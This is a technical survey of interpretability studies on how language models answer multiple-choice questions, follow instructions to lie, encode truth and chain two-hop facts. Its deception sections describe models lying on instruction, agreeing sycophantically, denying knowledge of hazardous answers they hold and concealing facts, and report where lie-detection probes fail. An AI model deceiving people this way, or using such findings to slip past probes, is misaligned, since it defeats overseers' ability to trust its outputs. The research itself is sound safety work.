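If a model first finds the right option's position and then looks up its letter, the position and the letter should appear at different points in the computation. Wiegreffe and colleagues found signs of this in Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers. They patched the residual stream at the final token, one layer at a time. When two prompts had the same letters but the right option in different positions, the patch changed the answer decisively at layer 24, mostly through a single attention head. When the right option stayed in the same position and only the labels changed, from letters to numbers, the key layer was 29. In a footnote, they suggest that layer 24 may supply the position and layer 29 the label.

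The researchers multiplied the residual stream at each layer by the final matrix to see which tokens the model would favor if it stopped there. With the labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not labels in the prompt. Olmo switched abruptly to the right labels at layer 29, and Qwen did so at layer 23. This did not happen when the labels were the numbers 1 to 4. An early preference for A to D that later layers must correct would fit Chinchilla's partial success with random letters, but nobody has looked for this preference in Chinchilla.

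Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested the two-step account more directly in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They patched between prompts that differed in both the position of the correct option and the letters used as labels. Suppose the original prompt labels its options A to D, and the other labels them Q, Z, R and X, with the third option correct. If the patch transfers the position, the model should answer C, the third letter in its own prompt, whereas if it transfers the letter, the model should answer R. They report generally strong evidence that models compute the position and then fetch the letter. Wong and colleagues, describing the same result, add that in the middle layers the order information moves from the correct label to the last token.

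Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed a more general form of this idea. In their account, a model gives one abstract ID to the first pair of associated items in a text, another to the second, and so on, regardless of what the items are. To answer a question about one item, the model retrieves whatever shares its ID. In a multiple-choice question, the ID would be "Nth item in a list".

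Models differ in how cleanly they separate an item's place in the list from its letter. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels, the activations at the labels in Llama-3.2-3B still grouped mainly by place. In Qwen3-8B, their arrangement changed substantially, which suggests that the model entangles place with alphabetical order. Chinchilla's mixture of the two may therefore be one variant among several and unrelated to its size.

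### Where the right option gets its mark

Later work changes the Chinchilla account most on where the model represents which option is right. The correct-letter heads receive this information through their queries, but several newer studies have found it in the keys of other heads.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic commercial model of undisclosed size. They asked it when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. They used a second network, trained to break activations into interpretable features, to split the attention scores into products of one query feature and one key feature. The heads that carried the answer responded to "correct answer" features at the tokens of the right option. Part of their attention score came from a constant component of the query,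 so these heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the prompt, and more strongly when the prompt calls for a choice.

In the terms used in the Chinchilla study, this is the product of an average query and a prompt-specific key, a product that carried no information in the correct-letter heads. The researchers tested their account by suppressing the features at the correct option and adding them at an incorrect one, which shifted the model's answer. They could not work out how the features arise because their decomposition leaves part of the activations unexplained. The published case covers only one question.

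Sun and colleagues also attribute control of the attention to the keys. In the heads that persuasive passages redirect, one direction in the activations at the option tokens largely determines which option gets the attention, and changing it changes the answer. In the main head of this kind in their Llama-3 model, three directions accounted for about 85% of the variance, and the four options lay at the corners of a tetrahedron. Patching within those three dimensions restored much of the right answer, while patching everything outside them had little effect. The tetrahedron is weak evidence of a shared mechanism with Chinchilla, because any four equally distinct choices produce one.

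Wong and colleagues found a direction at the line break after each option that marks whether the option is right. They copied it between prompts in which they had swapped the letters or the texts of two options. When they matched the options by letter, copying the direction restored 75% to 87% of the correct answer's logit in Llama-3.2-3B and 38% to 45% in Qwen3-8B. When they matched them by text, it restored almost nothing or made things worse. The mark therefore seems to be tied to the option's letter by the end of the line, well before the model has to answer.

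This is consistent with the Chinchilla result, because these heads read the options, while the correct-letter heads read the labels that precede the options. Plausibly, one set of heads uses marks in the keys to find the right option and passes its position to the final token, where that position becomes the query of the correct-letter heads. In Chinchilla, the content gatherers would be the first set, but this is untested because Lieberum and colleagues did not split the queries and keys of those heads.

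### What has been repeated at 70 billion parameters

The closest replication is a LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, which includes Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct. Its author looked for the heads with the largest direct effects, much as the Chinchilla team had, and found similar types, along with heads that attend to the line break after the correct option. The classification of the final heads therefore carries over to another model family at the same size, although the evidence comes only from direct effects and attention patterns, not patching.

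The post's main experiment moved the question to the end of the prompt, after the options. The model then processes the options before it reaches the question, so its representation of an option can't include whether that option is correct. On easy science questions, accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 91.8%, and nearly the same heads had the largest direct effects in both formats. The author concludes that "correct answer" features cannot be the main mechanism. The result is good evidence that the model can answer without these features, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use them when the question comes first, since two different routes could lead to the same final heads, a possibility the author also raises.

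Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, covered more models, 24 in total, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They took the query of a single head at the final token, computed its dot product with the key at the line break after each option, and chose the option with the highest score. They left out the position adjustment that these models normally apply to queries and keys. They picked the head using 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

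| Llama-3.1-70B, no worked examples | Model's own answer | One head's scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 72.9% | 75.9% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 69.5% | 85.2% |
| HaluDialogue (choosing a reply in a conversation) | 18.9% | 68.7% |

So at 70 billion parameters, too, the correct choice can be read from the match between a query and a few keys in one head, sometimes even when the model's output is wrong. But the best head is not always more accurate than the model's output. On MMLU, the older Llama-3-70B scored 75.3% by itself and 74.5% through its best head.

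These heads, however, work at the line breaks. Scores from the keys at the labels were almost useless without worked examples, though some heads did well when given five examples. Tulchinskii and colleagues call this consistent with the Chinchilla study. It is hard to see why, because Chinchilla's correct-letter heads attended to the labels in prompts without worked examples. They also describe their own heads as unaffected by the choice of label symbols, but the best four heads in Llama-2-7B got worse with new symbols. The best four in Llama-3-8B were much steadier.

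The causal evidence also comes from small models. Zeroing all the heads of this type reduced Llama-3.1-8B's performance to close to chance. In two other models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, both with additional training, removing these heads sometimes did no more damage than removing the same number of random heads.

No published study appears to have repeated the three-direction patching or the changed-label tests on another model of 70 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot rerun them on Chinchilla, because Google DeepMind never released it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a better method, which compares how queries and keys vary together under conditions that differ in only one feature. It recovers the directions for that feature alone, whereas singular value decomposition finds whatever varies most. Labelling the options B,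 D, A and C would provide a suitable contrast, because the first option would no longer be A.

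## Instructed lying in LLaMA-2-70b-chat: 46 attention heads

Unlike Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 2 models are publicly available. The largest has 70 billion parameters and as many layers and heads as Chinchilla. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) used its chat version to study how a model follows an instruction to lie. They got the lying model to answer correctly most of the time by copying in the outputs of just 46 heads from an honest run, though it is less clear what information those heads carry.

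### Getting a lie into one word

A false answer only counts as a lie if the model knows the right one. The team started from a public set of true-or-false statements on six topics and kept those that the much smaller LLaMA-2-7b-chat judged correctly with a probability above 85%. If the 70B model gets one of these wrong, it is unlikely to be because it doesn't know the answer.

Each prompt combined a system prompt, which sets the model's general behaviour, with a question asking whether a statement was true or false. The honest system prompt was Llama 2's standard one, and the lying prompts told the model to give wrong answers. The researchers wrote the start of the reply, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", so that the next token would be "True" or "False". Without this opening, the lying model tended to say "False" immediately but to put filler words before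 "True", which made it look biased towards "False".

The model answered over 95% of questions correctly with the best prompts to be honest, and often under 5% with the best prompts to lie. Guessing would give about 50%, so a score near zero means that the model computes the correct answer and then reverses it.

These prompts worked poorly on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, so the study has no small-model counterpart. Size alone probably doesn't explain this. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave one lying prompt to several newer models. On simple statements, Llama-3.1-8B lied more reliably than the 70B version, answering 10% correctly compared with 60%.

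### Where the representation of truth flips

Campbell and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on each head's output at the last token to predict whether the statement was true. They then tested probes from the honest runs on the lying runs, and vice versa. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes transferred well, with accuracy up to about 90%. After about layer 23, many fell to as low as 10%. A probe that is wrong 90% of the time still separates true statements from false ones, but with the labels reversed. The probe directions for the two conditions also went from nearly parallel to nearly opposite.

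The team proposes that the lying model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the result around layers 19 to 23. A second experiment also pointed to this region: when the team erased linear information about truth from five layers at a time, accuracy changed most for layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29. The attention layers before layer 40 add almost nothing directly to the choice between "True" and "False", so the negation happens well before the model writes its answer.

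However, at the last token the model is about to answer. It nearly always answers "True" to true statements in the honest runs and "False" in the lying runs, so a probe that had picked up the planned answer would show the same flip. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, found a similar reversal in Llama-3.1-8B, including in a task without any dishonesty. In that task, Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say on which side Bob sees it. The left-right direction reversed almost as much as the truth direction did under lying prompts. The flip is therefore poor evidence of dishonesty in particular, since it may occur whenever a model has to reverse an answer.

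### From five layers to 46 heads

The team ran the model on each statement twice, once with the honest prompt and once with the lying prompt, and copied head outputs from the honest run into the lying one. They patched five adjacent layers at a time over the last 25 token positions. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%.

Those five layers contain 320 heads. To find the important ones, the researchers patched all but one head at a time, leaving out each head in turn, and tested the model on 50 statements about scientific facts. Accuracy fell when the head left out was one of a group of 46, and did not change for the others. These 46 heads, 0.9% of the model's total, became the final set. Patching them alone brought accuracy on the whole scientific facts topic to 83%.

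Copying less from the honest run worked better, probably because patching certain heads was counterproductive. In the search, leaving them out raised accuracy. With invented numbers, suppose the wrong answer leads by 2 logits in the lying run. Patching the helpful heads shifts the difference by 3 towards the right answer, and patching some others shifts it back by 2. Patching all the heads therefore leaves the wrong answer ahead by 1, while patching only the helpful ones puts the right answer ahead by 1. Campbell and colleagues call the counterproductive heads inhibitory, but did not study what they do. They also suggest that patching many heads indiscriminately may add noise. Part of the gain could come from how the heads were selected, because the 83% includes the 50 statements used in the search.

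The number 46 is approximate. With 50 statements, a single changed answer was enough for a head to qualify, so some may have qualified by chance. The search could also miss redundant heads.

The number of token positions mattered a great deal:

| Positions patched | Correct on scientific facts |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.4% |
| Last 1 | 8.8% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% |
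| Last 20 | 81.1% |
| Last 25 | 83.0% |

Patching only the last position, where the probes had shown the flip, had very little effect. The largest gain came from extending the patch from the last 10 positions to the last 15. The prewritten opening takes up roughly a dozen tokens, so the added positions are near the boundary between the user's question and the reply.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Lie?* that the same boundary matters in Llama-3.1-8B. Chat models have a few formatting tokens at this boundary, which carry no content. When the researchers stopped those tokens from attending to the subject of the question (around layer 10) or to the words asking for a lie (around layers 11 and 12), the model lied less well. The combined result appeared to reach the last token around layer 13. In both models, much of the preparation for a lie seems to happen before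 the position where the answer appears.

### Other topics and other prompts

The team chose the 46 heads using one topic and one pair of prompts, then tested them on the other five topics. They also patched in the reverse direction, from the lying run into the honest one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Topic | Honest | Lying | Lying, patched from honest | Honest, patched from lying |
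| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific facts | 96.2 | 4.4 | 83.0 | 19.5 |
| Cities | 83.9 | 4.5 | 68.8 | 48.2 |
| Companies | 98.4 | 3.1 | 72.1 | 9.3 |
| Animals | 89.9 | 5.1 | 63.5 | 13.1 |
| Inventions | 81.1 | 19.7 | 40.2 | 35.4 |
| Chemical elements | 64.8 | 15.1 | 46.0 | 40.0 |

The heads matter outside the topic used to find them. Patching them gave only 46.0% accuracy on elements, but the honest model itself got only 64.8%, so the patch closed 62% of the gap between the lying and honest runs. It closed only 33% of the gap on inventions, compared with 86% on scientific facts. Scores near 50% are hard to interpret because a model that answered "False" to everything would get about half right, and the patching results are not reported separately for true and false statements.

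Small changes in wording had large effects. The patched model scored between 89% and 99% on every topic when the system prompt asked for answers "in a lying manner" and the reply began with a different opening. It scored between 30% and 53% when the prompt asked for answers "in an inaccurate manner" and the reply kept the original opening.

When the prompt asked for "deceptive" answers, patching the 46 heads could largely undo the lying but could not cause it. Patching from the honest run into the lying run restored accuracy to between 54% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Patching in the other direction left the honest model's accuracy between 63% and 95%, and slightly raised it on inventions and elements.

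### A switch for honesty, or just the answer?

The activations copied from the honest run may contain the correct answer, because both runs in each pair concern the same statement and the honest run has computed that the answer is, say, "True". If so, the patched model would respond correctly because it had received that answer, with no change to anything resembling honesty. The result therefore does not establish that the 46 heads control whether the model lies, though that is the natural reading.

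The patch must carry information that depends on the instruction. A record of whether the statement is true cannot explain the result, because its truth value is the same in both runs. The information could be the instruction itself, in effect a switch between honest and dishonest answering, or the answer the model reached by following the instruction.

Transfer across topics doesn't help to decide, because every test statement came with its own honest run, which could supply its own answer. A better control would copy the activations from a run on a different statement. Suppose the lying model is processing a true statement, so that it answers "False" without a patch:

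| Source of the copied activations | Answer if the heads carry a switch | Answer if they carry the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest run, same statement | True | True |
| Honest run, another true statement | True | True |
| Honest run, a false statement | True | False |
| Lying run, a false statement | False | True |

Campbell and colleagues report only the experiment in the top row, where the two explanations agree. The experiments in the bottom two rows would distinguish them. The one in the second row is still needed to check that a patch from an unrelated statement works at all. Lieberum and colleagues used mismatched pairs of this kind in Chinchilla. The model gave the letter from the other question, so the patched components did carry the answer.

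Another option is to average a head's output over equal numbers of true and false statements, which would keep a switch for lying but largely cancel the individual answers. Yang and colleagues came close to this in Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted average activations from lying runs into honest runs, and a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in behaviour. It is unclear from their description whether each average mixed true and false statements, so the individual answers may not have cancelled.

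The best evidence for something like a switch comes from ablation, because setting a head to zero cannot supply the model with an answer. Huan and colleagues zeroed heads in Llama-3.1-8B while it was following instructions to lie. Removing 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced lying to the model's usual error rate on such questions. In one example, with 20 heads removed, the model stopped calling Jeff Bezos a line cook and described him as the founder of Amazon. That knowledge must have come from the rest of the model, so the removed heads do not simply hold the right answer, though they may serve other instructions besides lying.

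Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on the 46 heads in LLaMA-2-70b-chat. Campbell and colleagues wrote that the flip they saw could be a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit or something to do with answer tokens. The safest description of their patching result is that these heads carry enough information to change the answer, in a form that depends on the instruction.

### Truth directions up to 70 billion parameters

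In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) learned a steering vector that points from false statements to true ones. They avoided the problem of matching statements by learning the vector from one set of statements and applying it to another. They worked with Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and did not ask the models to lie.

The representation of truth seemed to become more general with model size. In the 7B model, statements like "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" clustered by surface features, such as the number words they contained. The 13B model separated true statements from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The 70B model separated them along a common direction for both. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons also reached over 95% accuracy on Spanish translations.

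To test whether the models use such a direction, Marks and Tegmark added it to the residual stream while a model judged whether translations were true, or subtracted it. If $PD$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_{*} - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

where $PD^+$ and $PD^-$ are the values for true and false statements without intervention, and $PD^-_{*}$ is the value for false statements after adding the direction. A score of 1 (the name is short for normalized indirect effect) means that the model treats false statements as confidently true as it does genuine true ones. The table gives scores for two directions, one learned from statements about cities and their negations, and the other from likely and unlikely text that made no factual claims.

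| Direction learned from | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about geography can change a 70B model's true-or-false answers about vocabulary, about as well as it does at 13B. Because it was learned from geography, the direction cannot contain the answer to any particular translation question. But it may not represent truth itself. True translations are also much more probable as text than false ones, and the direction for likely text produced a good part of the effect when shifting answers one way. Marks and Tegmark add that their simple statements cannot be used to separate "true" from "commonly believed".

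In the two smaller models, patching showed that information about a whole statement collects at the punctuation mark that ends it. The 70B model showed this pattern for statements about cities but not for translations. The interventions were tested on translations, so adding the direction worked well at 70B even where patching had not found the pattern.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why such directions exist. In text where true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false, recognizing which kind is present helps to predict what comes next. A one-layer model trained on such data first memorized individual facts and only later separated true from false.

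### Lies the model was not told to tell

Instructing a model to lie makes for a clean experiment, but a model that deceives without being told to is more worrying. Work on newer 70B models suggests that findings about instructed lying apply only partly to uninstructed deception.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared instructed lying with sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's mistaken claim. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output changed between prompts with a wrong claim and prompts with a correct one, and made a separate ranking using lying and honest prompts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the top 72 heads in the two rankings had 26 in common, when chance would give about one, but nearly two thirds of the heads in each differed.

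The causal evidence concerns a related set of heads, which respond to false claims both when a user asserts them and when the model only has to judge them. Patching these heads as a group restored about 13% of the difference between clean and corrupted runs in both Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, while patching random heads did not help. Replacing the related heads' outputs with averages did not have the expected effect in either model, though it did in Mistral-7B. Pandey attributes the missing effect to redundancy in large models, but the result would look the same if the 70B models did not need these heads.

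Intervening on a direction worked better than intervening on the heads. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B raised its rate of agreement with wrong claims from 3.5% to 30.5%. The model therefore seems to use a signal that the user is wrong when it disagrees. This gives some support to the title's claim, but going along with a mistaken user is a mild form of deception.

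Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) made a more direct test on Llama-3.3-70B in *The Geometry of Lies*. They trained a probe on statements that a model had processed under honest and deceptive instructions, then applied it to lies from a benchmark. In one part of the benchmark, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has been shown to know it. The probe's score is how often it ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so chance is 0.5. On these denials it scored 0.11 at layer 20 and 0.94 at layer 40. Even at layer 40, it caught none of the 139 lies when they set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

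Much of the probe's high score at layer 40 also comes from wording. Nearly all the lies in this part were denials of knowledge, while most of the honest answers were not. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge scored 0.92 without looking inside the model. Among identically worded replies, the probe's score fell to 0.78, only slightly above the 0.73 reached by the best random directions.

Al Zami and colleagues also tried steering in 27 role-play scenarios where the model had an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. Adding a direction derived from deceptive and honest characters cut the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20. Adding the probe's direction, learned from instructed lies, lowered it by only 0.09, which could be chance. The test was small, and a single AI reader scored the answers. The direction that worked may have changed how the model spoke rather than whether it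 decided to conceal the fact.

Other tools have also had mixed results. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that internal features labeled as deception-related failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying, although prompts about insider trading produced more distinct patterns in 8B and 70B Llama models. Researchers studying instructed lying can copy activations from a matching honest run, but they have no such run when a model lies on its own initiative. Nobody seems to have shown that the 46 heads, or their counterparts in a newer 70B model, control that kind of lie.

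## Two-step factual questions: the same experiment from 7 to 70 billion parameters

The Chinchilla and lying studies used tasks that smaller versions of their models did badly on, so neither could compare a mechanism across sizes. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) ran the same experiment on six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". One way is to work out that John Lennon performed "Imagine" (the first hop) and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono (the second hop). Lennon, whom the prompt doesn't name, is the bridge entity.

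A model could also answer without first identifying Lennon, for example if "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often appeared together in its training data. Biran and colleagues concluded that models do take both steps, the first in earlier layers and the second in later ones, and that they often fail because the first step finishes too late. The 70B results only loosely support the claim that models take both steps in this order, and they hardly support the explanation for the failures.

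### Selecting the questions

The team built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they dropped any question that the model got right with a part missing, as in "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". A model that completes the second correctly may associate the song directly with Ono.

The experiment used two sets of cases for each model. In the correct cases, the model answered both the full question and the first hop correctly. In the failed cases, it answered each hop correctly on its own but got the full question wrong. LLaMA 3 70B had 656 correct and 595 failed cases, and LLaMA 3 8B had 379 and 371. These two models belong to the same family, so they give the cleanest comparison of sizes, although each was tested on its own selection of questions.

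### Reading the bridge entity with Patchscopes

To find out where a model identifies Lennon, the team used Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). This form of activation patching is used to determine what an activation contains rather than whether it changes an answer.

The researcher runs the model on the question and saves the residual stream at one position and layer, for example at "Imagine" after layer 10. A second prompt lists a few names with short descriptions (for example, Syria is a country in the Middle East) and ends with a placeholder, "x". The researcher overwrites the residual stream at the placeholder with the saved vector and lets the model continue. If the model then describes John Lennon, the researcher concludes that the vector encodes him.

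Biran and colleagues saved a vector at every layer, inserted each one at every layer of the second run, and sampled three continuations each time. They counted an entity as readable if at least one continuation was about it. They did this for the last token of the title, where the first hop ends, and for the last token of the question ("is"), where the model has to answer. The table gives the share of cases in which they could read each entity and, in brackets, the average first layer at which they could read it.

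| | 8B, correct | 8B, failed | 70B, correct | 70B, failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge, at the title | 46% (8.9) | 46% (11.9) | 63% (27.1) | 57% (29.2) |
| Bridge, at the last position | 37% (14.3) | 25% (15.3) | 46% (35.2) | 46% (34.5) |
| Answer, at the last position | 74% (13.5) | 40% (17.2) | 86% (30.7) | 50% (35.9) |

The 8B model has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80. The bridge therefore first appears at a similar relative depth in both, 28% of the way through the 8B model and 34% of the way through the 70B model.

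The rise from 46% to 63% is harder to interpret because some of it may come from extra attempts. With three continuations for every combination of layers, the 8B model had about 3,000 chances to name Lennon, and the 70B model had about 19,000. The number of attempts can't explain all the differences between models, though, because Pythia 6.9B, an older open model with 32 layers, reached 75%.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also warn that the layers after the patch can add information. A vector that encodes only the song might lead the model to mention Lennon while describing the song. A successful reading therefore shows that the model can produce Lennon's name from the vector, not that the vector already encodes information about Lennon or that the model uses this information to answer the original question.

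### The order of the two steps

In both models, the bridge becomes readable at the title before the answer becomes readable at the last position, as the sequential account predicts. The gap is 4.6 layers (14% of the model's depth) in the 8B model, but only 3.6 layers (less than 5%) in the 70B model.

At the last position alone, the order is reversed. In the 70B model, the answer first appears there at layer 30.7 on average and the bridge at layer 35.2. The same happens by smaller margins in LLaMA 3 8B and LLaMA 2 13B, but not in LLaMA 2 7B or the two Pythia models. If the model carried Lennon to the last position and looked up his spouse there, Lennon should be readable before the spouse. Biran and colleagues point out that the bridge appears later at the last position than at the title, which is consistent with information moving from the title to the last position. They don't discuss why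 the answer appears there before the bridge.

The reversal may be an artefact of averaging. At 70B, the team could read the bridge at the last position in 46% of correct cases and the answer in 86%, so the two averages cover different sets of questions. Another possible explanation is that the bridge arrives in a form that Patchscopes cannot decode.

Alternatively, the model may take both steps at the title. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before the title, so the model could find Ono while processing "Imagine" and pass only her name forward. The team did not look for the answer at that position.

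### Blocking the path between the two positions

Attention knockout ablates a single connection between two positions. The researcher sets the attention score to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero, so the later position receives nothing directly from the earlier one. Biran and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the title in seven adjacent layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed.

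The paper reports that important information moved between the two positions in 90% of correct cases at 70B and 78% at 8B. On average, it first moved at layer 29.1 in the 70B model and layer 10.2 in the 8B model. However, these figures count a case if any one of three methods detected it: knockout, reading the bridge at the last position with Patchscopes, or finding that a layer's output there, multiplied by the final matrix, favoured the bridge above all other tokens. Only knockout tests whether the model needs the connection, and the paper doesn't give a separate figure for it. A window of seven layers also covers 22% of the 8B model but only 9% of the 70B model.

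Even a separate figure would not settle the question about Lennon. However the model finds the answer, the last position must get information from the title, and knockout blocks all of that information, whether it is about the song, the singer or his wife.

### Back-patching and the number of attempts

If different layers store different facts, a model that identifies Lennon only in a late layer may already have passed the layers that could supply his spouse's name. Back-patching tests this by saving the residual stream at a later layer, running the same question again, and inserting the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer. The earlier layers can then process a result that the model has already computed.

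The table shows how many failed questions this fixed. A model with $L$ layers offers $L(L-1)/2$ pairs of a later and an earlier layer.

| Model | Layers | Pairs | Fixed, patching at the title | Fixed, patching at the last position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 630 | 63% | 62% |
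| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |

A question counted as fixed if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and the pair could differ between questions. Nobody could obtain these accuracies in practice, because choosing the pair requires knowing the answer. Biran and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the figures as the method's potential. They also report that back-patching kept 100% of the correct cases correct, but by the same rule this means only that at least one patch for each question left the answer correct.

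The rule makes it easier for deeper models to succeed by luck. If each patch had a one in a thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, independently of the others, at least one would succeed on 39% of questions with 496 pairs and on 96% with 3,160. Real patches are not independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the true effect must be smaller. But the number of pairs doesn't explain the ranking of the models. LLaMA 2 13B has more pairs than the 7B version and did worse, and Pythia 6.9B did best at the title despite having the fewest.

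Biran and colleagues do not say that they tried every pair of layers, though their maps of successful layers suggest a broad search. More importantly, they report no control, such as inserting a vector from an unrelated question. Without one, the improvement from 8B to 70B is not evidence that back-patching helps larger models more, and we can't tell how many of the repairs at any size depend on the vector's contents.

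Controls in other experiments suggest that accidental success is common. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) applied a related kind of patching to school mathematics problems in Llama 3.1 8B. It took about 65,000 patches that had led to the right answer and replaced each inserted vector with a random one of the same length. The right answer still came out 20.7% of the time, so the vector's content clearly mattered, but about a fifth of the successes did not depend on it. Since the sample included only patches that had already worked, this figure can't be used to correct the 57%.

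Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, ran the missing control on back-patching itself, apparently in the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. The questions asked for the weekday after two successive shifts, and the control inserted a vector from a question with a different answer. Serval sampled 78 pairs of layers and retested the best two. In the first run, copying from layer 16 to layer 13 gave 36.7% correct answers against 29.0% for the control, while copying from layer 19 to layer 10 barely beat the control. In the second run, copying from layer 19 to layer 10 did better, with 40.0% against 31.2%. Serval concludes that effects of this size are "not a reliable signal" of where the second hop takes place. The test was stricter than the original because it used one pair of layers for all questions, and the model was much smaller.

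### Whether failures come from being late

The Patchscopes readings are a more direct test of lateness. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge first appears at the title 3.0 layers (9% of the model's depth) later in failed cases than in correct ones. In the 70B model, it appears 2.1 layers (less than 3%) later. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appears slightly earlier in the failed cases.

The 70B model also had the right answer readable at the last position in 50% of the cases it failed. Many of its failures may therefore happen after the second hop, when the model selects its output. In such cases, a back-patch that corrects the output might only strengthen an answer already present.

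In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) used activation patching to compare correct and failed two-hop questions in three smaller Llama models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the failed cases, the higher layers at the position of the first relation mattered more to the output than in the correct ones. This gives some support to the idea that the models fail because information from the first hop becomes available too late, only near the top of the model.

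### A second comparison that reaches 70 billion

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately in LLaMA 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where Stevie Wonder is the bridge that links the two hops. They measured how strongly a model recalled him by multiplying the residual stream at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" by the model's final matrix and taking the log probability of the first token of his name.

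For the first hop, they checked whether this recall was stronger with "Superstition" in the prompt than with another song, such as "Thriller". They also tried changing the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". For the second hop, they intervened. They nudged the residual stream $x$ in the direction that most increases recall of the bridge,

$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha\, \nabla_x \log P(\text{bridge})$$

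and checked whether a very small nudge made the model's output more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If the model uses the bridge to find the mother, it should. The table shows how often each test succeeded at the best layer.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hop, changing the song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, changing the relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
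| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

The evidence for the first hop gets stronger with model size, mostly between 13 and 70 billion parameters, but the evidence for the second hop does not. Picking the best of 80 layers could again favour the largest model, but far less than in back-patching, because each percentage is an average over all the prompts, measured at a single layer.

The second-hop result varies widely with the type of question. For questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem, the test succeeded at least 82% of the time at every model size. Only five of the 52 question types passed 80% at 70B, down from ten at 7B. The nudge changes only one layer and one route, so Yang and colleagues think their figures may be underestimates.

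These results are consistent with the other study's finding that the answer is readable more often at 70B, because that finding covers only questions the model got right. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) likewise found that larger models do not reliably close the gap between knowing two facts and combining them. Models computed the intermediate result on some questions and went directly to the answer on others, but the method they used was only weakly related to whether they were right.

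### The dispute over layer order

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the main challenge to the sequential account. The team tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions of two, three and four hops. For questions that the models answered correctly, the team used the same Patchscopes procedure to compare the first layer at which the first bridge was readable at the subject of the question with the first layer at which the final answer was readable at the last position.

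| Llama 3 8B | First bridge, average layer | Final answer, average layer | Questions where the answer came first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| Three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| Four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

With four hops, the answer becomes readable before the first step does, which is the reverse of what a strict sequence requires. Liu and colleagues report no such inversion with two hops. That is true of the averages, but they did find it in 37% of individual two-hop questions where both entities were readable. They also found the two-hop answer at the subject token, at layer 5.2 on average, only slightly after the bridge. This makes it more plausible that models can take both steps at that token.

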